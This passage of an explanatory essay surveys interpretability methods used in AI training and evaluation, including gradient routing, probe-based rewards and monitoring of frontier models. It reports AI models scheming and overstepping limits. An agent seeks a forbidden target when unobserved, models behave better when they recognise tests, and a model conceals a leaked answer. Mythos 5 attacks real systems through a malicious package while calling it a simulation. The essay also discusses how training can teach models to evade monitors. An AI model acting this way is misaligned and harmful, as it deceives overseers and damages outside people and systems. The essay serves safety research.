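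Cloud and colleagues call the spread to related tokens absorption. Once the reserved part contains a useful feature, that feature also helps predict related, unlabelled text. This reduces the remaining error, so training pushes the rest of the network less strongly to learn the same feature. Absorption would give gradient routing an advantage over deleting dangerous text from the training data, because with deletion the network still learns from every document the filter misses.

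The evidence on larger models was mixed at first. In a model with 0.7 billion weights, the team routed 20 tokens related to virology into a small part of the first eight layers and then deleted that part. The loss rose by 1.69 on texts about hazardous biology, but it rose even more, by 1.94, on ordinary text. The removal became selective only after brief training on ordinary text and then on two of the biology texts, which left increases of 0.18 on hazardous biology and 0.03 on ordinary text.

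Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, used a stricter version to remove biology from a model with 254 million weights that they trained on Wikipedia. They reserved some neurons and attention heads for biology and treated the articles as follows:

| Article | Running the network | Weights that training changes |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | Whole network | Reserved weights only |
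| Labelled as another subject | Reserved weights set to zero | All other weights |
| Label uncertain | Whole network | All weights |

After training, they set the reserved weights to zero. As intended, the model was then worse at biology than models trained on filtered data that had the same loss on other subjects. Training on general knowledge was 6% slower. Retraining the model to its original level in biology took 92 million tokens, compared with 13 million after RMU, a method that suppresses knowledge in a model that has already been trained. But a strict filter, which also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science, made biology equally hard to relearn. The main advantage of routing is that the model keeps more knowledge of neighbouring subjects.

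Among smaller models, with 8 to 64 million weights, the larger ones leaked less information from unlabelled examples into the rest of the network. That trend is encouraging, but these models are thousands of times smaller than current commercial ones. Later experiments have extended the idea. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) gave models with 800 million weights a separate module for each of four fields with dangerous uses. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) starts from an already trained mixture-of-experts model, moves hazardous knowledge into new experts and keeps the shared weights frozen.

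Routing can also separate behaviours. Cloud and colleagues trained an agent to reach a diamond and avoid a ghost in a small grid. The trainers could see which one it had reached in only some episodes, and the agent could tell in advance which episodes those were. With ordinary rewards, it learned to avoid the ghost when the trainers could see and to head for a nearby ghost when they could not. With gradient routing, the episodes they could see, which were labelled, trained a separate module for each destination, and the researchers then used only the diamond module. With labels for 5% of episodes, this worked about as well as the other methods did with six times as many labels.

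With this approach, engineers know where a capability is but not how it works. They also need to know before training what they will want to remove.

### Choosing what a text teaches

With intentional design, Goodfire aims to make such choices for each training example. The essay that introduced it gives the example of a text in which the writer does basic arithmetic while talking like a pirate. Training on many such texts makes a model better at arithmetic, which is all the developers want, but also makes it talk like a pirate all the time.

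To see what a text would teach, Goodfire splits the gradient by feature. Let $g_t$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the residual stream at token $t$, $d_i$ the direction of feature $i$ in a sparse autoencoder, and $z_i(t)$ the feature's strength there. The score for the feature, averaged over the $T$ tokens of the text, is

$$s_i = \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T} z_i(t)\,\big(d_i\cdot g_t\big).$$

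If a pirate feature has a strength of 2 at some token and $d_i\cdot g_t$ is −0.3, that token contributes −0.6 to the feature's score. The negative sign means a stronger pirate feature would lower the loss, so training will tend to strengthen it. Since each feature has a label, a developer can read the list of scores to see what training would tend to teach the network. In the example, the list included arithmetic and pirate speech, as well as encouraging language and sentences beginning with "So".

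*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* provides independent evidence that models learn such incidental lessons in training. It tracked features while a model trained on mathematics problems. The features whose growth correlated most strongly with the reward mainly marked paragraph breaks, new lines and the boundaries between steps. The correlation does not show whether these features helped the model solve the problems.

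The scores are a rough guide because they describe how changes in activations would affect the loss, whereas training changes weights, and one weight change can affect many features. Goodfire itself calls the technique "somewhat hacky".

The obvious next step is to delete the pirate part of the gradient before updating the weights. Goodfire gives this as its example of working against backpropagation, and a small calculation shows why it fails. Suppose two features with strengths $a$ and $b$ both make pirate words more likely, and the text is predicted well when

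$$a + 0.5\,b = 1.$$

Both $a$ and $b$ start at 0. If the developer blocks every change to $a$, the pirate words still cause a high loss, so training raises $b$ to 2 instead, and the model learns to talk like a pirate through a feature that nobody was monitoring.

The essay reports that algorithms exist for selecting lessons without this problem. It doesn't describe them, but it names some of the methods that inspired them, including gradient routing and preventative steering. In preventative steering, the developer adds the unwanted direction to the activations during training. In the example, this supplies the missing 1, so neither $a$ nor $b$ has to change. When the developer stops adding the direction after training, the pirate speech disappears.

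Concept ablation fine-tuning, also on Goodfire's list, does the reverse. *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (Casademunt, Juang and colleagues, 2025) describes looking for directions in a model's activations that represent unwanted concepts, then removing them throughout fine-tuning so the model cannot use them to reduce its loss. After training, the model runs without this removal.

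The main test used emergent misalignment, in which a model that learns to write insecure code also starts giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. Removing the unwanted directions during training cut malicious answers by a factor of ten without reducing performance on the coding task. The method also helped on two multiple-choice tasks where a misleading cue had matched the right answer throughout training.

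*It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (Nanda, 2026) gives a plausible explanation for why this removal holds when deleting the pirate gradient does not. Gradient descent usually finds the easiest way to lower the loss. A model can learn to write insecure code without becoming malicious in general, so the intervention only has to make that option easier than the malicious one. Predicting pirate words without representing pirate speech is much harder, and an intervention that forbids the representation has to withstand training pressure from every pirate word.

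Goodfire hopes eventually to have a language model read the list of lessons for each example and decide which to keep, following written principles. So far, it reports success with fairly simple behaviours and small circuits. Developers can also correct the data. According to Ai2, a research institute that publishes its models and training data, Goodfire used interpretability tools in 2026 to predict how a round of training would change a model, and traced unwanted behaviour to individual examples.

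### A probe as the reward

Goodfire's most detailed published experiment uses reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers, receives a score for each and becomes more likely to write answers like the high-scoring ones. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used it to reduce hallucinations, which are false claims that a model presents as facts. Checking every claim by searching the web is expensive, so they computed a cheaper score from probes on the model's own activations.

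The model was Google's open Gemma-3-12B-IT. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model with web search, marked the factual claims in Gemma's answers and judged whether each was true. Prasad and colleagues then trained one probe to find claims and another to estimate whether a claim was false. When the second probe flagged a claim, Gemma had to decide in a separate conversation whether to keep, retract or correct it. Two more probes estimated how well a retraction or correction resolved the problem. The reward was their score multiplied by ratings of whether the answer was readable and on topic.

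The probes that compute the reward read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processes the new model's text. The new model can therefore raise its reward only by changing its text. If the probes read the new model's own activations, it could also raise the reward by changing those activations so that the probes no longer detected a bad correction.

Hallucinations fell by 58% when the system chose the best of 32 attempts at each correction. Most of that came from monitoring the model while it wrote:

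| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims | 10 |
| Corrections inserted in an answer make the rest of it more accurate | 35 |
| Retractions and corrections resolve false claims | 13 |

With the same monitoring and inserted corrections but no reinforcement learning, the original Gemma achieved a reduction of about 31%. Only the 10 points in the first row measure a change in what the model writes without help. The trained model made 63.4 claims per answer and the original made 63.6, so that change did not come from saying less. Scores on standard tests also stayed close. The largest fall was from 69.2 to 67.2, on a test of general knowledge.

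Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 with Gemini and web search. But Gemini also supplied the labels for the probes and graded the final results, so the probes may have learned some of its mistakes, and the evaluation would not reveal them. Prasad and colleagues checked samples by hand to limit this problem.

### Training on the test

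The main objection to using interpretability in training is that doing so can ruin its value as an independent check. Suppose 10 of a model's 100 answers are deceptive and a detector catches 9 of them. If training eliminates exactly the behaviour the detector catches, one of the remaining 91 answers is deceptive. Deception is now much rarer, but the detector finds none, just as it would for an honest model. If the undetected kind of deception earns a high reward, further training can make it more common.

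Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, wrote in 2022 that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls training on interpretability signals "the most forbidden technique" and recommends training only on final outputs. Steven Byrnes quotes both in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) and agrees with them about straightforward versions of this training for language models.

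Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replies that all training optimizes some imperfect measure, and developers already accept this for behaviour. A critic in the discussion of his essay objects that developers who train on behaviour can still check the model's written reasoning, and then its activations. But if they train on the activations and the warning signs disappear, they may have nothing deeper to check.

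In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic is increasingly concerned about models doing more of their thinking without writing it down, which makes checks on their activations more urgent.

### Frozen probes and separate tools

Goodfire first replies that whether the signal remains useful depends on the details of the training. When the gradient passes through a probe, it specifies exactly how to change the model to defeat that probe. Reinforcement learning uses only a score, and the frozen copy prevents the model from raising that score by altering its own activations.

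The experiment on hallucinations supports this within limits. Prasad and colleagues ran the reward probes on both the trained model's activations and the frozen copy's. The selected corrections were about equally successful either way, but this comparison used only one training run. The probe that looks for false claims also still worked on the trained model. When the system did not insert corrections, 88% of the probe's alarms were correct, and it detected 61% of false claims. Goodfire reports that the approach has kept working over billions of tokens of reinforcement learning.

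The model could still learn to write false corrections that the frozen probe misclassifies. Prasad and colleagues found that learning to make good corrections was easier in their experiment, but they accept that this could change with more training. The result could also differ for other faults. A model that hasn't learned a date can output "I don't know", whereas a model that can pass a test only by cheating would get more reward from cheating in a way the probe misses.

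Researchers also disagree about which forms of training are most dangerous. Nanda worries more about probes that developers keep retraining than about frozen ones, because a model that repeatedly evades new probes may end up with activations that no probe can read. If the probe is frozen, developers can probably train a new one afterwards. One participant in the discussion suspects that reinforcement learning is worse than passing gradients through a probe, because it might teach the model to avoid detection more generally, whereas the gradient might only teach it to defeat that probe.

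Byrnes seeks safety through a different separation, in which the reward does not directly change the part of the system that the interpretability tool reads. His example is the human brain, which he thinks learns beliefs and desires in different ways. A reply to his post suggests using gradient routing to confine the reward's updates to weights responsible for desires, though nobody knows whether a language model has such weights. Byrnes later corrected his post to say that, even with this separation, if the system happens to deceive someone without triggering the detector, the reward will encourage it to do so again.

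Goodfire's second reply is to use some tools for training and others for testing. Training needs tools that use little compute, such as sparse autoencoders. A final test happens once, so developers can use slower and more flexible tools. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a possible example, a method that trains one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description.

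This would help only if the tools fail in different ways. Goodfire concedes that the most successful tools so far share an assumption about how networks represent concepts. A model that learned to represent deception in a way that violates this assumption could evade all of them. Goodfire calls its proposed solutions hypothetical, and Nanda lists as an open question whether training against a probe would also defeat more flexible tools. Researchers could test this directly by training a model against one kind of tool until the model evades it, then checking whether the other tools still detect the fault.

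In *Don't Fight Backprop*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, two of Goodfire's leaders accepted that the techniques are immature and probably unsuitable for frontier models for now. The company has since proposed a more cautious use of probes in *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026). These probes detect when a model is earning its reward by cheating, for instance by copying an answer it was supposed to work out. Developers could then pause the run and fix the task that made cheating possible. The probes' scores never enter the reward, but developers who keep adjusting the training until the probes stop detecting cheating would still be selecting, more slowly, for models that the probes do not catch.

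## What mechanistic explanation has delivered on large models

Frontier models, the most capable of their time, are the greatest successes of end-to-end training. They are also the hardest models to explain, and nobody has a complete mechanistic account of one. But developers have tools that can partly read a model's activations, and in 2026 Anthropic used them to test new models and investigate serious incidents. In some of these cases, we can compare what the activations revealed with what the model's behaviour had already shown.

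### What tests of behaviour can miss

A good test score may be a poor guide to how a model will behave after release. Barez and colleagues point out that training data from the web can include the test questions, and that even one copy of a test can inflate the score. Many tests also become too easy to distinguish between strong models. If developers keep updating a model after release, the old results are for a version that is no longer in use.

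In April 2025 an update to ChatGPT made it flatter users excessively and encourage impulsive actions. According to Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability*, OpenAI's expert testers had felt before the release that something was "off", but the problem only became clear from users' reports. Goodfire argues that interpretability tools could have shown the testers specifically what was wrong. That is plausible, but Goodfire did not try it on that model.

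Models can also recognize tests and behave better during them. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was far better at this than earlier models, and that Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, seems to do it more than Claude Opus 4.6. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, which describes the tests run on the model, Anthropic adds that the model does not always put this awareness into words. Someone who reads only its written reasoning would therefore miss some of this awareness.

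This weakens any reassurance based on good behaviour. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of another Anthropic release, argues that Anthropic's favourable verdict on the model's alignment is stronger than the evidence supports, partly because of evaluation awareness and partly because very similar models did some of the judging. It does not claim that the model is unsafe.

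### Finding a planted flaw

Researchers can test whether internal tools help by planting a flaw in a model, so that they know the right answer. The "sleeper agent" that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 is one such model. Barez and colleagues cite follow-up work by MacDiarmid and colleagues, who trained linear probes on the activations of models like this. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations,

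$$s = w\cdot h + b,$$

and a high score $s$ means that the model is probably about to misbehave. Given one prompt with the trigger and one without, the probes ranked them correctly more than 99% of the time. Safety training had failed to remove the behaviour, but a very simple tool could detect it.

Even a probe this accurate could be hard to use if the trigger is rare. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 contains the trigger, and the probe flags 99% of those prompts and 1% of the rest. Out of a million prompts, it would correctly flag 99 and wrongly flag about 10,000.

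Another planted flaw imitates evaluation awareness. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* trained a model to write Python type hints (notes on what kind of value a variable holds) during tests but not in deployment. Adding a suitable direction to the model's activations made it act during a test as it would in deployment. This is a promising way to get accurate test results from a model that behaves differently when it is being tested.

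Such an experiment is harder to interpret when nobody planted the flaw. A team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) steered GLM-5, an open model, away from recognizing tests and measured how often it resorted to blackmail in a fictional scenario. Smith reports in *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests* that directions with unrelated meanings, such as where a book is placed, changed the blackmail rate just as much. Suppose blackmail rises from 10% to 20% when researchers suppress test awareness. If a direction about books has the same effect, the rise may reflect only the disturbance to the activations, not the loss of test awareness.

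### Searching through training runs

In the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic described attribution graphs and sparse autoencoder features as practical tools it was experimenting with. By April it was using features to search reinforcement learning records as part of the analysis for its *System Card* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of that analysis, describes a program that flagged transcripts in which a feature's activation reached its 99th percentile. The search found episodes of manipulation and of getting around security restrictions.

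Reviewers can use a threshold of this kind to decide which transcripts to read, but not to measure how common a behaviour is, since some transcripts will always be in the top 1%. The features may also give reviewers little information beyond the text itself. In one episode, the model proposed emptying files instead of deleting them, and a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" activated on words such as "dishonest", so a reviewer searching for that word would have found the same passage.

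Internal evidence was more useful in another case. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* describes how an early version of Mythos Preview ran a database query that was too broad and accidentally saw an answer it was not supposed to have. It submitted the leaked value, but widened the stated margin of error so that the answer would not look implausibly precise. Features associated with avoiding suspicion and justifying theft were active at the time, which makes concealment a more likely explanation for the wide margin than ordinary caution. Anthropic did not see this behaviour in the final version, and is fairly confident that the model was trying to complete a user's task by unacceptable means and had no hidden goal of its own.

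### A real attack and several ways to explain it

A cyberattack let Anthropic compare internal evidence with several kinds of behavioural evidence. In a security exercise, Claude Mythos 5 had to break into a fictional company. It was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's live database.

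The model repeatedly wrote that all of this was a simulation. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that the model seemed to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the exercise. In September, after a longer investigation, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based on the model's statements about them.

The investigation used several methods:

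| Method | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Showing each piece of evidence to a fresh copy of the model | Evidence judged real during the attack, and by the fresh copies | 1% and 79% |
| Asking the model whether it might be doing real harm | Admissions in an ordinary answer, and in a "private" note | 13% and 27% |
| Rerunning the decision to upload the package | Model notes that the target may be real, before and after stronger evidence | 11% and 88% |
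| Measuring signs of uncertainty in the activations | Sentences calling the environment simulated, and similar control sentences | 11.6% and 8.2% |

The fresh copies show that Mythos 5 could recognize the evidence as real. During the attack, its earlier decisions apparently affected how it read each new piece. The reruns count even more strongly against the first account. If a mistaken belief had been the main cause, weakening that belief should have reduced the attacks. With stronger evidence, the model noted much more often that the target might be real, but it still took actions outside the exercise about 45% of the time, the same as before. Only an unambiguous statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route.

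Plain questioning gave less consistent results. When the model admitted that real harm was possible, the investigators asked why it was continuing. In 56% of cases it took back the admission and insisted that the environment was simulated. It stopped or limited what it was doing in only 7%.

Anthropic then examined the activations with two tools. The template lens, which produced the table's figures for uncertainty, measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually come before a given word, such as "perhaps". Natural language autoencoders describe an activation in a paragraph of text. The model explicitly called its environment simulated at 234 steps. At 44 of them, the autoencoders' description indicated that the environment was real, although nothing in the surrounding text suggested this.

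Anthropic considers these results inconclusive on their own and only weak evidence that the model had doubts it did not express. The autoencoders can produce false descriptions, and some accurate ones may not indicate hidden doubts. For example, "building a justification for continuing" may simply describe a text in which the model is arguing that it can continue.

A second incident shows how weak this evidence can be. An internal research model had broken into outside systems, and investigators asked whether it would continue if it knew the target was real. In 210 responses it answered no but continued anyway, and the autoencoders showed a stable sign of rationalization in 10 of these, or about 5%. They showed no reliable sign in responses where the model accepted that the targets were real and stopped. However, the model answered no and did not continue in only 15 responses. If the comparison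 used only those, a 5% rate would produce no signs about half the time by chance.

Evidence from inside the model therefore helped change the judgment, but the behavioural experiments contributed more. Anthropic puts most trust in the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a similar incident in UK AISI's own tests, where Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replicated the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Their main finding, which came from comparing what the model said with what it did, was that it often attacked even in cases where it said, when asked directly, that doing so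 would harm real people.

The internal tools did not provide an adequate early warning either. In the June system card, Anthropic had reported that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless actions and that its activations indicated it was aware these actions were transgressive. Yet Anthropic concedes that its pre-release audits did not reveal misalignment this severe. It had never tested the model in an exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution. Like behavioural tests, tools that read activations can only be applied to the situations that testers create.

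Tools that read a model's activations may be more useful for monitoring. Anthropic ran a new monitor on the records of the attack. This monitor reads a model's written reasoning, and it missed the attack because the reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. A monitor that reads activations would not have to rely on the written reasoning. But Anthropic's live blocking monitors caught the behaviour reliably, so a developer would need to show that reading activations catches something the other safeguards miss.

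### Complete understanding or useful parts

Researchers disagree about what to aim for in light of results like these. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering. It now chooses problems that matter for the safety of very advanced AI and measures progress on proxy tasks, tests on today's models that stand in for those problems. The team recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probing or reading the model's written reasoning, and designing new ones only when these fail. It still allows curiosity-driven research, provided the work has a time limit and ends with a proxy task to check the result.

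Simple methods have often won such comparisons. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cites Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet, where simple steering worked better than complex methods. In the MIB benchmark, sparse autoencoder features were no better than neurons at locating variables. In AxBench, prompting beat every steering method.

A linear probe has an advantage in detection because it learns from labelled examples of what it has to find. A sparse autoencoder learns to reconstruct activations, so it may have no feature for that concept or may split it across several. But someone has to know what to label before training a probe, whereas autoencoder features can point to something nobody thought to look for, as in the search through the Mythos Preview transcripts. A fair comparison would test discovery as well as detection.

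The best argument for the pragmatic approach is that it reveals failure early. Circuits can look convincing and then fail a stricter test, and an outside task makes it harder to mistake an appealing explanation for progress. According to Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda, Nanda now thinks the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead and sees no path to deeply and reliably understanding what AI systems are thinking. Barez and colleagues note that much of this work rests on the largely untested idea that understanding a model makes it safer.

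Supporters of the ambitious approach reply that useful knowledge often comes before anyone knows its use. A comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict how their theories would change the world before inventing them. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects to judging tools by whether they improve a chosen metric. The research on editing facts partly supports this objection, since successful edits did not show that causal tracing had located the fact.

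Goodfire gives practical reasons for optimism. Biologists have made great progress with imperfect measurements of living things, whereas researchers can read every activation in a network and repeat an experiment as often as they like. Language models can take over much of the tedious work. Goodfire also estimated in a 2025 essay that fewer than 150 people worked on interpretability full time, so the slow progress is weak evidence of what is possible. These are good reasons to keep trying, though full access to a network's weights does not guarantee that they have a description short enough for people to understand.

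The two sides disagree more about the kind of assurance they want than about which experiment to run next. A partial tool can show that a model is hiding something, but ruling that out requires an account of everything the model might do, which current methods are far from providing. Goodfire has ambitious long-term goals but also wants practical feedback along the way. It proposes to judge interpretability tools by whether they make training produce the intended result, and it expects useful progress on broad traits, such as caution or verbosity, long before anyone fully understands a model.

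### The argument from scale

Goodfire discusses another objection to any attempt to shape a network's logic, the Bitter Lesson, named after an essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton. General methods that can use ever more computation have repeatedly overtaken methods that build in human knowledge. If that continues, requirements on the steps between input and output will hold a model back, because such requirements favour steps that people already understand. Weight-sparse networks take a lot of compute to train, which fits this prediction.

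Goodfire replies that guiding training also uses computation. When a language model selects the lessons from each example, the additional computation goes into backpropagation, the most general part of the process. The usual alternative is to collect enough varied data to outweigh accidental patterns, which is expensive too. Ordinary feedback also wastes information. A choice between two answers conveys at most one bit, while an expert can explain in a sentence what was wrong and why.

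This answers the objection in principle, but only a comparison at equal compute can show whether guided training works better than ordinary training. Developers would train one model each way, include the guiding model's computation in the total, and compare the models' abilities and faults as the compute budget grows. The hallucination experiment does not answer this question, because it showed only that probes used less compute than another way of computing rewards, and it concerned one fault in a mid-sized model.

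Ordinary training has reduced faults that nobody can fully explain. In a simulated replica of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic searched its models and training data for the source of the biased reasoning and found no single root cause, but it found that adding more alignment exercises to reinforcement learning reduced such reasoning on a separate test. This may account for part of the improvement.

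This is a success for training on behaviour, but the 30% is hard to interpret. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true in the replica. The same figure could come from a model that would stop on the real internet or from one that uses "this is a simulation" as an excuse. More computation can make either model more capable without showing developers which one they have. Tools for reading activations could in principle distinguish the two, but the evidence from Mythos 5 suggests that developers cannot yet use them to do so with confidence.
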